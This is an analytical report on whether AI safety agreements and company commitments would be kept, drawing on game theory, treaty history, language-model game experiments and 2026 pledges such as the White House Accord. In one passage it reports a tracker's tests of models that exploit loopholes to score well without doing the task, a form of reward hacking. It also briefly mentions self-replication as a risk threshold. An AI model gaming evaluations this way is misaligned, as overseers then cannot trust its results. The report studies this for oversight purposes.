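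*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* simulates the collective-risk game that Milinski and colleagues ran with students. Players that held back at first and made up the shortfall later outcompeted players that contributed a steady fair share. An AI agreement that sets only a final target may encourage the same delay, so agreements should also require early steps that others can see.

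Copying may be a poor model of how a handful of frontier developers behave, because they plan ahead and can't learn from a catastrophe that ends the game. The earlier simulation of auditors also gave weaker results with 10 companies than with 50. Simulations are most useful for finding which assumptions a result depends on, because a planner can change one assumption at a time and rerun the model.

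### Language models as players

A language model can read a treaty and choose a move in seconds, so designers may be tempted to use one in place of a diplomat when testing a treaty. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how 15 models choose in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. They used GPT-5.1 to turn risks from a public catalogue of AI risks into two-player games and to discard poor scenarios. In the main test, each model played against itself.

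The table shows how often the models chose the action that was best for both players together. In chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and both suffer most if neither does. In the battle of the sexes, both sides want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

| Game | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Battle of the sexes | 47% | 23% | 68% |
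| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Simple coordination | 80% | 50% | 92% |

Across all the scenarios, including a few with no conflict of interest, the average was 61 per cent.

The main reason to doubt that any AI model can stand in for a government is that models behave so differently from one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated 2 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 per cent, so a planner could get almost any answer by choosing the model.

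The models' choices also depended on wording. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models made the jointly best choice 10.6 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models raced about 91 per cent of the time. Rewriting a briefing paper doesn't change a government's incentives, though its officials may also be sensitive to wording.

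Models and people have also responded differently to the same simulated crisis. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compared human advisers with an AI in a December 2024 war game about Taiwan. The humans consistently tried to raise the stakes and show that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively. A planner who had tested an agreement only on the AI would have underestimated the risk of escalation.

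An AI opponent can seem convincing and still be a poor guide to the real one. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés, who judged whether its behaviour was plausible, as did outside specialists on Russia. Such judgements can catch obvious errors but can't show that Moscow would make the same choices. The experts may also share the AI's mistakes if both learned from the same public record.

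Language models are better used to look for flaws in a plan. Cobben and colleagues added five arrangements to the games and tested them on six of the models. A trusted mediator that privately recommended actions raised the share of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, contracts and messages backfired. Models often pressed ahead when they learned the other side would give way, and the share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages.

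The exact figures are weak evidence about governments, but the pause between two countries has the same danger. It becomes a game of chicken if the wronged country would rather let its rival win than restart the race.

### Asking critics to break the draft

Adversarial review needs only a draft and someone who knows the actor well. ControlAI's treaty proposal, *A Narrow Path*, would stop development of the most powerful models for 20 years. The critique mentioned earlier, from an event ControlAI co-hosted, examined how the treaty might fail in China.

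| What the treaty assumes | How it could fail | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators are independent | Officials and companies press the regulator to overlook small violations, then larger ones | Rely on competence and outside verification, as in China's civil nuclear sector |
| Local governments enforce national rules | Officials protect a local AI company by delaying inspections and filtering what regulators see | Send central or international inspectors |
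| Companies can't easily avoid limits on computing power | A company trains several models below the limit on untracked chips, then combines them | Record activity on the chips and check training records |
| China will keep wanting to comply | Once China makes enough advanced chips itself, losing foreign supplies no longer hurts | Build in lasting rewards and penalties from the start |

The local-government failure has a precedent. Under China's 2013–2017 plan to cut air pollution, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

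The loss of leverage over chips is probably the most serious problem, because it would remain even if every regulator were honest. In the compliance condition, *F* shrinks as China's own chip supply grows, so an agreement can meet the condition at signing and fail it five years later. The trick of combining smaller models is less convincing, because merging separately trained models doesn't reliably produce a much stronger one. However, a company could also spread a single training run across several sites.

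A critic can show that a failure is possible but usually can't say how likely it is. Reviewers may also look hardest at the country they distrust. The critique acknowledges that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be the greater obstacle, so the review should cover them too.

### Playing the actor most likely to break ranks

A planner can combine these methods in a short procedure:

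1. **Name the likeliest defector.** For each actor, estimate how much better complying is than its best alternative, and pick the actor with the smallest margin. If an actor's ranking of the outcomes is unknown, as China's is, test the plan under each plausible ranking.
2. **Have someone play it to win.** Choose a person who knows the actor and didn't write the plan. Score the player by the actor's own payoffs, and allow delay, deception and withdrawal as well as open violations.
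3. **Hold the other players to the terms.** They can use only the inspectors, evidence and penalties that the plan provides, and they need as long to respond as real governments would.
4. **Record which assumption failed.** "China cheated" doesn't tell the planner what to fix. "The plan assumed 12 months to respond, and the player needed 6" does.
5. **Repair the plan and play again.** Use a new player, and start some games late in the agreement.

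Starting the game late would matter for Gan's 36-month pause, where the country that is behind is the most likely to defect. Someone playing that country might well comply in the first month, but by month 24 the burden of deterring a breakout would exceed what either country gains from the agreement.

A plan that survives a few games may still be weak. If a skilled player had a 26 per cent chance of breaking it on each attempt, ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. After 30 failed attempts, the planner could rule out a success rate above about 10 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence, but only for players as resourceful as the ones who tried.

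## Checking whether actors keep their promises

Once an agreement takes effect, a planner can record what the parties do instead of relying on experiments and war games. The obvious measure is the share of promises they keep, though scholars of international treaties have argued since the 1990s about what a high share means, and the same doubts apply to AI companies.

### Why a good record can mislead

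Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states tend to keep their treaties, and that those that fall short often haven't decided to cheat. Officials are busy, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of working out again whether it serves the national interest. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so negotiators have also shaped its terms to suit their governments. Chayes and Chayes trace most failures to vague wording, a lack of capacity, and social or economic changes that governments can't control. On this view, clearer rules, technical help and more openness improve compliance more than punishment does.

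Chayes and Chayes treat this tendency as a useful assumption, because they don't think anyone can measure how often states comply in general. It isn't clear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also point out that compliance doesn't guarantee success. Members of the whaling convention stayed within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

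In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that high compliance doesn't show that enforcement is unimportant. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts. Orchestras that have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states avoid negotiating treaties they expect members to break. Because of this selection effect, compliance with existing treaties is weak evidence of whether states would comply with more demanding ones.

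Downs and colleagues correct for this by measuring a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose developers already test each model for two weeks before release, and each further week costs a developer €10 million. They are considering four agreements. A developer that breaks any of them loses €30 million of business if its customers find out.

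| Testing required | Extra testing | Gain from cheating | Kept if cheating loses €30 million? | Kept if it loses €60 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | None | €0 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | €20 million | Yes | Yes |
| 6 weeks | 4 weeks | €40 million | No | Yes |
| 10 weeks | 8 weeks | €80 million | No | No |

If developers sign only what they expect to keep, compliance is 100 per cent with either penalty. The larger penalty doubled the most extra testing that developers would agree to, from two weeks to four, but compliance rates alone would not show this.

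Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. If one cheats, the other suspends the treaty. A two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent tariff cut. Even permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

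This argument shows that a good compliance record can't prove enforcement unnecessary. Some violations may still be accidental, and if a developer misreads a vague rule, clarifying the rule would help more than raising the fine. But a planner should check case by case whether vague wording, short deadlines or a lack of capacity explains a violation. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, for example, was clearly worded and gave countries adequate time, and states with more political capacity were no better at complying with it.

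An agreement's depth is harder to measure than compliance, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing a treaty's requirements with conditions when states signed it or with the earlier trend, but both estimates are crude. Even the Montreal Protocol's excellent record is hard to interpret, because substitutes for the restricted chemicals arrived quickly and states might have cut their use anyway.

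### Two arms-control treaties

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited declared sites and monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. Both sides had been deploying new missiles of this kind in the years before the treaty, so the treaty achieved deep cooperation as well as good compliance.

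Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. According to American intelligence, Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty could permit each kind of test separately, but together they helped Russia develop a banned weapon. Russia denied the accusation. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

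Even if inspections had continued, inspectors who visited only declared sites might have missed the new missile. The collapse shows that a long record of compliance doesn't guarantee that the parties will keep complying once their incentives change.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspection regime. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Until then, anyone who relied on official declarations would have recorded the Soviet Union as compliant.

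The selection effect also appears within this treaty. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing. To comply, the Soviet Union would have had to close a programme it wanted to keep.

The treaties differ too much for the comparison to prove that inspections would have stopped the Soviet programme. Missiles are easier to count than germs, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending when he signed the INF Treaty. Inspectors can count the chips in a large AI data centre much as they counted missiles, but a small team improving algorithms would be harder to find, like a hidden laboratory.

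### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

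The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score | Difficulty in reading the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that don't make them pass automatically |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Companies have reason to publicise rewards, so the gap is probably real |
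| Protecting model weights | 17% | Companies may keep good security measures secret |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent for the commitment on model weights, but only 17 per cent is consistent with the scores they describe for individual companies. The eight companies that make audio or images averaged 84 per cent on marking AI-made content, still the best result for any commitment.

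All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the gap is another selection effect.

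### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025. At that point, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 had not fully kept their promises.

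METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, it showed that twelve companies had published frameworks and six had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung as failures too, which brings the total to eight of the 20 companies.

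A company can publish a framework without promising much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Those industries have had decades to develop their standards, so low scores are partly to be expected. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

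The wording of the frameworks is a greater obstacle to checking compliance. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause. A company can't break a promise that it "may consider" pausing. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### Results up to December 2026

The latest broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology. The institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3.

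| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, but still had not published a framework two years later. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

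These grades cover much more than whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between editions, but the institute had added indicators on military use and safety incidents, which may explain part of the change. The evidence that companies weakened their pledges is more useful to a planner than the overall grades, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

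In September OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. By December it was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. This is real follow-through, but it is impossible to tell whether it fully keeps the pledge without knowing how much access the evaluators have.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, a step that some of them had accepted in September's voluntary accord. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to check whether the auditor sees anything important.

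Researchers can also test released models without relying on what companies disclose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the safety startup Gray Swan launched in December. In its tests of whether models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. A company can't improve these results by rewriting its policy. But the tests can't show whether companies keep promises about unreleased models, security or internal decisions.

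### What public evidence misses

A score based on public documents combines how well a company behaves with how much it publishes. A company that keeps 80 per cent of its promises but publishes proof for only two-thirds of those would score 53 per cent. So would a company that keeps 53 per cent and publishes proof for all of those. A score can also fall because a company publishes less, even if its conduct hasn't changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before.

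Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got credit for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

These studies also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because they don't compare what each company did with what it would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it and what they changed. Such a report would help only if outsiders could verify it. Verifying promises about security or secret models requires the inspectors and protected whistleblowers described earlier.

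### Warning signs

Compliance can weaken long before anyone openly breaks a promise, and a planner should watch for four signs.

Companies may start to miss deadlines. xAI released a draft safety framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of May 10 to finish it. Dataconomy reported that xAI missed the deadline. The draft applied only to unspecified future models not yet in development. xAI published a framework later that year. A short delay matters little by itself, but more if the company releases new models in the meantime.

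Promises are harder to judge when a company redefines the thresholds that trigger them. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint" that led to further evaluation. It may have had good technical reasons, but it was now promising to do less in response to the same test result.

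Quiet edits are changes a company makes without drawing attention to them. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and journalists at The Intercept noticed. OpenAI said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer, and the new version still banned using its services to develop weapons. But someone who read only the new version wouldn't have known about the broader ban.

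The most serious sign is an exception made just before a rule would apply. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the requirements for its next security level, which no longer had to stop theft by some insiders with access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later, it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The old rule may have been unrealistic, since it is very hard to protect a model from the staff who run it. Still, a company that relaxes a rule shortly before having to meet it gives outsiders little reason to trust its other rules.

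Both of Anthropic's changes are easy to find because the company publishes a list of them. A company without such a list could weaken its commitments further and appear more consistent. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time, and they say that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable revision from a retreat without a record of changes and the reasons for them. An agreement should therefore require that record. It should also delay any weaker rule from taking effect for several months, so that nobody can relax a safeguard the week before it applies.

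A planner should also keep scoring companies against their original promises. Otherwise, a company that is breaking two of its ten promises could raise its compliance score from 80 to 100 per cent by deleting those two, without changing its conduct.

### Telling a cheap promise from a costly one

To judge what a kept promise reveals about an actor, a planner needs to estimate what the actor gave up by keeping it. The table gives rough estimates for four promises by AI companies.

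| Promise | Gain from breaking it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Almost none, since reporting attracts customers | All 16 White House signatories did so |
| Publish a safety framework | Small | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories did so by December 2025 |
| Protect model weights | Moderate, since strong security is expensive | 17% average score on public evidence |
| Pause alone if safeguards are inadequate | Potentially enormous | Four leading developers have weakened or dropped their pledges |

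The records measure different things, and secrecy probably lowers the score for security. Still, companies kept the promise that required the least and retreated from the one that required the most, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

Keeping one promise that requires a large sacrifice can be stronger evidence of sincerity than keeping many easy ones. Suppose a planner thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. A sincere developer keeps an easy promise 95 per cent of the time and an opportunistic one 90 per cent. If the developer keeps ten such promises, and each is independent evidence, the planner should raise the probability that it is sincere only from 50 to 63 per cent. If a sincere developer would keep a promise requiring a large sacrifice 90 per cent of the time and an opportunistic one 20 per cent, seeing the developer keep that single promise should raise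 the probability from 50 to 82 per cent.

The planner can estimate the sacrifice by comparing how the actor's conduct changed after the promise with how the conduct of similar actors that didn't sign changed over the same period. If the share of signatories that pay outsiders to find flaws rises from 40 to 70 per cent, while the share among similar non-signatories rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the promise probably accounts for about 10 points of the signatories' 30-point rise. This estimate may still be too high if the signatories were already planning to improve.

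The planner should also ask whether the actor ever had a good opportunity to cheat. A developer that promises to delay dangerous models hasn't yet had to keep that promise if none of its models has been dangerous enough to delay. Its record becomes informative only when it has a profitable model ready, a rival close behind and evidence that the model fails the agreed test.

An agreement can create small, early tests by requiring each party to give up something valuable in the first few months, such as a fixed share of its computing power for safety research. If a party refuses, the others learn of the problem while they still have time to respond. Compliance shows only that a party will make a sacrifice of that size, since a developer planning to break the agreement later might accept a small loss to gain its rivals' trust.

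## Applying the test to proposals from 2026

The same five questions apply to three proposals from 2026: who must comply, what each party would gain by not complying, how others would find out, who would respond, and why outsiders would join. Amodei's plan begins by placing outside evaluators in AI companies and ends with an agreement between rival states. The White House Accord is a voluntary promise by six companies to adopt controls and audits. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a proposed deal between the United States and China that would lead to a pause and later a restart.

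### Amodei's three steps

The steps that Amodei proposed in September 2026 need different actors.

| Step | What it involves | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | An outside team with lasting, employee-like access checks whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and reports incidents | Any developer alone |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers together, with government support |
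| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it | Governments only |

Amodei doesn't insist on this order, but he considers the evaluators essential for verifying any later promise to slow down. They would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, so they could notice a broken promise before rivals saw a new product.

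A developer can take the first step alone because it can host evaluators without training its models any more slowly. It risks leaks and embarrassing findings, but it may gain the trust of customers, recruits and regulators. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would also accept the second step.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

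According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can make METR remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information.

These terms are stronger than the ones Anthropic first wanted. CNA adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but outsiders may need information that a company wants to protect in order to judge a model's risks.

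METR is the only evaluator to have reached Anthropic's top tier, and the others have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier would see more and could publish without approval.

OpenAI was also allowing some embedded evaluators by December. Anthropic has gone a little beyond the first step by delaying its next model.

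In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of examined practice.

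His objection is stronger for rare violations than for frequent ones. Suppose a company makes 200 decisions a quarter that its safety rules cover, and the evaluators can check 20 of them at random. If the company breaks the rules in 10 of them, the evaluators have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If it breaks the rules only once, the chance is 10 per cent. Six people could therefore catch a company that is habitually careless, but they would probably miss a single secret training run unless somebody told them where to look.

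Anthropic's employees can talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

The evaluators may also lack independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Even an honest evaluator may soften a report if it could lose future access by writing a harsh one.

### Where the motive to comply weakens

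In the second step, developers would have to give up speed, so each could gain by not slowing down while the others did. In his November essay, Amodei proposes that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI can speed up its own development, and the pace of frontier AI generally.

The limits on AI building AI would be especially tempting to break. Suppose a limit allows AI to double the speed of a company's research, and one company secretly lets AI quadruple it. If no one acts for three months, that company will have done research that would take 12 months without AI, while its rivals will have done six months' worth. The rivals would need another three months at the permitted speed to reach the same point. That is a large lead when the best American companies are only a few months apart.

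Evaluators inside the company might notice the violation, but its rivals might not hear about it. Infobae reports that Anthropic considers information about its computing power and training commercially sensitive, but a rival would need some of it to check the company's pace. Reporting only whether the company is keeping to the limits would avoid much of this problem.

If one developer speeds up, someone must respond, but without a law other developers can do little except speed up too. Antitrust law may also prevent them from agreeing to slow down in the first place. In September, Amodei argued that companies should work on voluntary standards while governments prepare laws, because legislation takes time, as The Indian Express reported.

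In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to slow down. Whatever Amodei's motives, a trailing rival has reason to suspect rules the leader helped write.

States could respond if the federal government doesn't. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Without one, California and New York could enforce stricter rules, though their current fines are far too small to deter a company from taking a three-month lead.

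Amodei's third step is for the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Aarne and Petrie's model helps to show when China might accept. With their earlier values, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each state, and racing is worth 0.27 to a state with a 20 per cent chance of winning or 0.68 to a state with a 50 per cent chance. If an agreement that kept China behind were worth 0.5 to it, China would accept if its chance of winning the race were 20 per cent and refuse if it were 50 per cent.

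This partly supports Amodei's position, because chip restrictions lower China's chance of winning and so make an unequal deal more attractive to it. But the restrictions also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and the deal becomes less attractive to China as it succeeds in making them. An unequal deal also gives China more reason to cheat, as in Gan's game.

The weakest condition in Amodei's plan is compliance in the second step. American developers could slow down for some months without China, but nothing yet deters one of them from speeding up instead. The most useful change would be a federal law that set the limits, required evaluators at every frontier developer and made the penalty for a violation larger than the gain from it. Trump's opposition makes such a law unlikely for now.

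### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon also met Trump but didn't sign.

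The one-page document commits each company to four layers of oversight, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
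- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories accept that governments may later turn its terms into law.

A company would gain little by breaking the Accord because it requires so little. None of the four layers limits training speed or requires models to pass a test before release, so a developer could comply with all four and still race. Most of the signatories already had some internal controls, so even perfect compliance might be weak evidence of whether they would accept tighter limits.

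The board committee may be the most valuable layer because executives under pressure to release a model would have to explain a bad audit to directors who are supposed to be independent. But a committee that shares the executives' priorities may accept their explanation.

### Putting the Accord into practice

On December 3, officials met representatives of the six companies and set the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

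| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have the board committee review compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for those auditors to check. Starting early could help if the auditors point out gaps in the draft standards. But an auditor that helps a company write its standards will later judge its own advice.

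Each company can also choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord requires no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop shared standards in regular meetings.

Suppose half of all new models have a serious flaw. A thorough auditor finds 60 per cent of those flaws and a lenient one finds 10 per cent. Each discovery delays the release by a month, which costs the company $100 million in profit. Choosing the thorough auditor therefore costs the company an average of $25 million more per model, before the auditor's fee. Unless customers, insurers or regulators can tell the two auditors apart, the company's only benefit is protection from the flaw itself.

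Auditors have made a similar complaint. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces come from people whose firms sell audits and could profit from stricter rules, but they are probably right, because the lenient auditor in the example would win the contract.

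The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. Licensing could be slow, and few people know how to audit frontier models. However, a public standard that every auditor had to apply would make lenient audits easier to spot without requiring the government to license anyone.

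### Who could enforce the Accord?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. The Cato Institute says this gives a voluntary commitment some force. The FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

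This threat works best against specific promises. If a company falsely says that an independent auditor has tested every model, the FTC has a clear case. But if the company promises "robust" controls, it can argue about what "robust" means. Companies that fear the FTC therefore have a reason to keep their standards vague.

Using audit reports in court may cause a similar problem. The Cato Institute expects the reports to help judges distinguish negligence from an accident. A careful developer could use its reports as a defence, but a careless one would be safer with an auditor that found nothing.

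The government could add enforcement later. On October 4, Trump established a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August.

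Mandatory reports would give outsiders more evidence if the penalty for hiding an incident were heavy enough. It isn't clear how strictly the Trump administration wants to oversee AI developers. In June it ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts that order with the lighter "self-policing" that Trump endorsed in September.

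Companies outside the Accord have little reason to sign it. They would gain some goodwill by signing and lose nothing by refusing. Nvidia's signature could have given them more reason, since most AI developers need its chips, but the four layers don't restrict whom Nvidia supplies.

The Accord's weakest condition is compliance, because the document doesn't define a violation clearly enough for anyone to punish it. The most helpful change would be to have every auditor publish a pass or fail result against the same public standard. A company's false claim to have passed would then be specific enough for the FTC to test. This would make the promises more reliable, but it would slow the race only if the standard required a company to hold back a model that failed.

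### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over most AI research and two countries race to control the results. In Plan A, the United States and China would first make a deal, later pause AI development and eventually restart it. A threat to destroy computing capacity would back the deal.

If the two governments made the deal before the pause, they could count chips and test inspections while neither was giving up much, and each would learn how the other behaved before having to rely on that behaviour. But early good conduct would be only weak evidence of later compliance.

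Both governments would have to prefer the deal to a race. They might if they feared losing control of AI, or if each thought it could well lose the race. A pause is also easier to accept than a permanent ban, because neither country gives up the benefits of advanced AI forever.

Critics doubt that the parties would accept such a deal, and current evidence supports them. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media have attacked Amodei's much milder proposal. Supporters can reply that the plan is meant for governments that have become more worried, but they should then say what would make those governments worry.

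### What inspectors could miss

Critics also ask about gaps in verification. Small hidden sites are one, and research that improves algorithms without using many chips is a larger one.

Hidden research could matter most when development restarts. Suppose both countries keep the same number of chips during the pause, and inspectors verify every one. If one country has secretly found a way to get twice as much from each chip, it restarts with twice its rival's effective computing power. Counting chips and checking training runs would not have revealed this advantage.

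The restart would be dangerous even if both countries were honest. In Gan's illustrative game, where computing power doubles every six months, a pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. By month 18, each country would have eight times as much computing power as at the start. If the deal then simply ended, they would resume the race with far more capacity to develop AI quickly. The deal should therefore limit how fast they restart, and each country would have to keep complying after the pause ended.

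### The threat to destroy computing capacity

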